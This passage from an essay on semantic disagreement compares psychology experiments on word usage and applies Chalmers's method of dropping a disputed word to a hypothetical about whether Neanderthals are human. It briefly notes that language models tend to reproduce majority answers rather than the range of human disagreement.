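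So these models came closer to reproducing common answers than the range of disagreement. Newer models may reproduce that range better, but agreement with the majority wouldn't show it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) classifies the risks to knowledge when models reduce something ambiguous to a single reading.

### Disagreeing about the word, the facts or the values

Two people may give different answers about a new case because they use the word differently, believe different things about the case, or disagree about how to treat it. Only a difference in usage is direct evidence against a shared extension, and experiments on people vary in how well they can isolate this difference.

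| Study | Did participants have the same facts? | Could their values affect the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Labov | Yes, from the drawings | Hardly |
| McCloskey and Glucksberg | No, they relied on what they knew | Hardly |
| Malt and colleagues | Yes, they saw the same containers | Hardly |
| Marti and colleagues | No, they relied on what they knew | Yes, at least for politicians |
| Rose and colleagues | Yes, from the story | Perhaps, because of John's promise |
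| Guilbeault and colleagues | Yes, they saw the same shapes | Hardly |

A student who denied that a stroke is a disease might have had a narrow concept of disease, or might not have known what a stroke was. McCloskey and Glucksberg's design can't distinguish these explanations, but Labov's can, because everyone could see how wide the cups were.

Rose and colleagues also gave everyone the same facts, but some participants may have been thinking about which boat John had to lend to keep his promise. In 2011 Chalmers proposed separating such questions by no longer using the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. John's friends agree about the history of every plank. If they also agreed about which boat he should lend them, their dispute about which is Drifter would be only verbal. The experimenters didn't ask participants which boat John should lend.

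Chalmers's test could also be applied to the hypothetical case of surviving Neanderthals. Experimenters could give everyone the same detailed description and ask whether Neanderthals are human. They could then ask, without using the word "human", whether anyone may own Neanderthals, hunt them or drive them off their land. If people disagreed only about whether Neanderthals are human, the word would have no single extension in common use, but this would matter little because people would still agree about how to treat Neanderthals. If they also disagreed about treatment, the answers alone wouldn't show whether people's use of "human" had shaped their moral views or the other way round.
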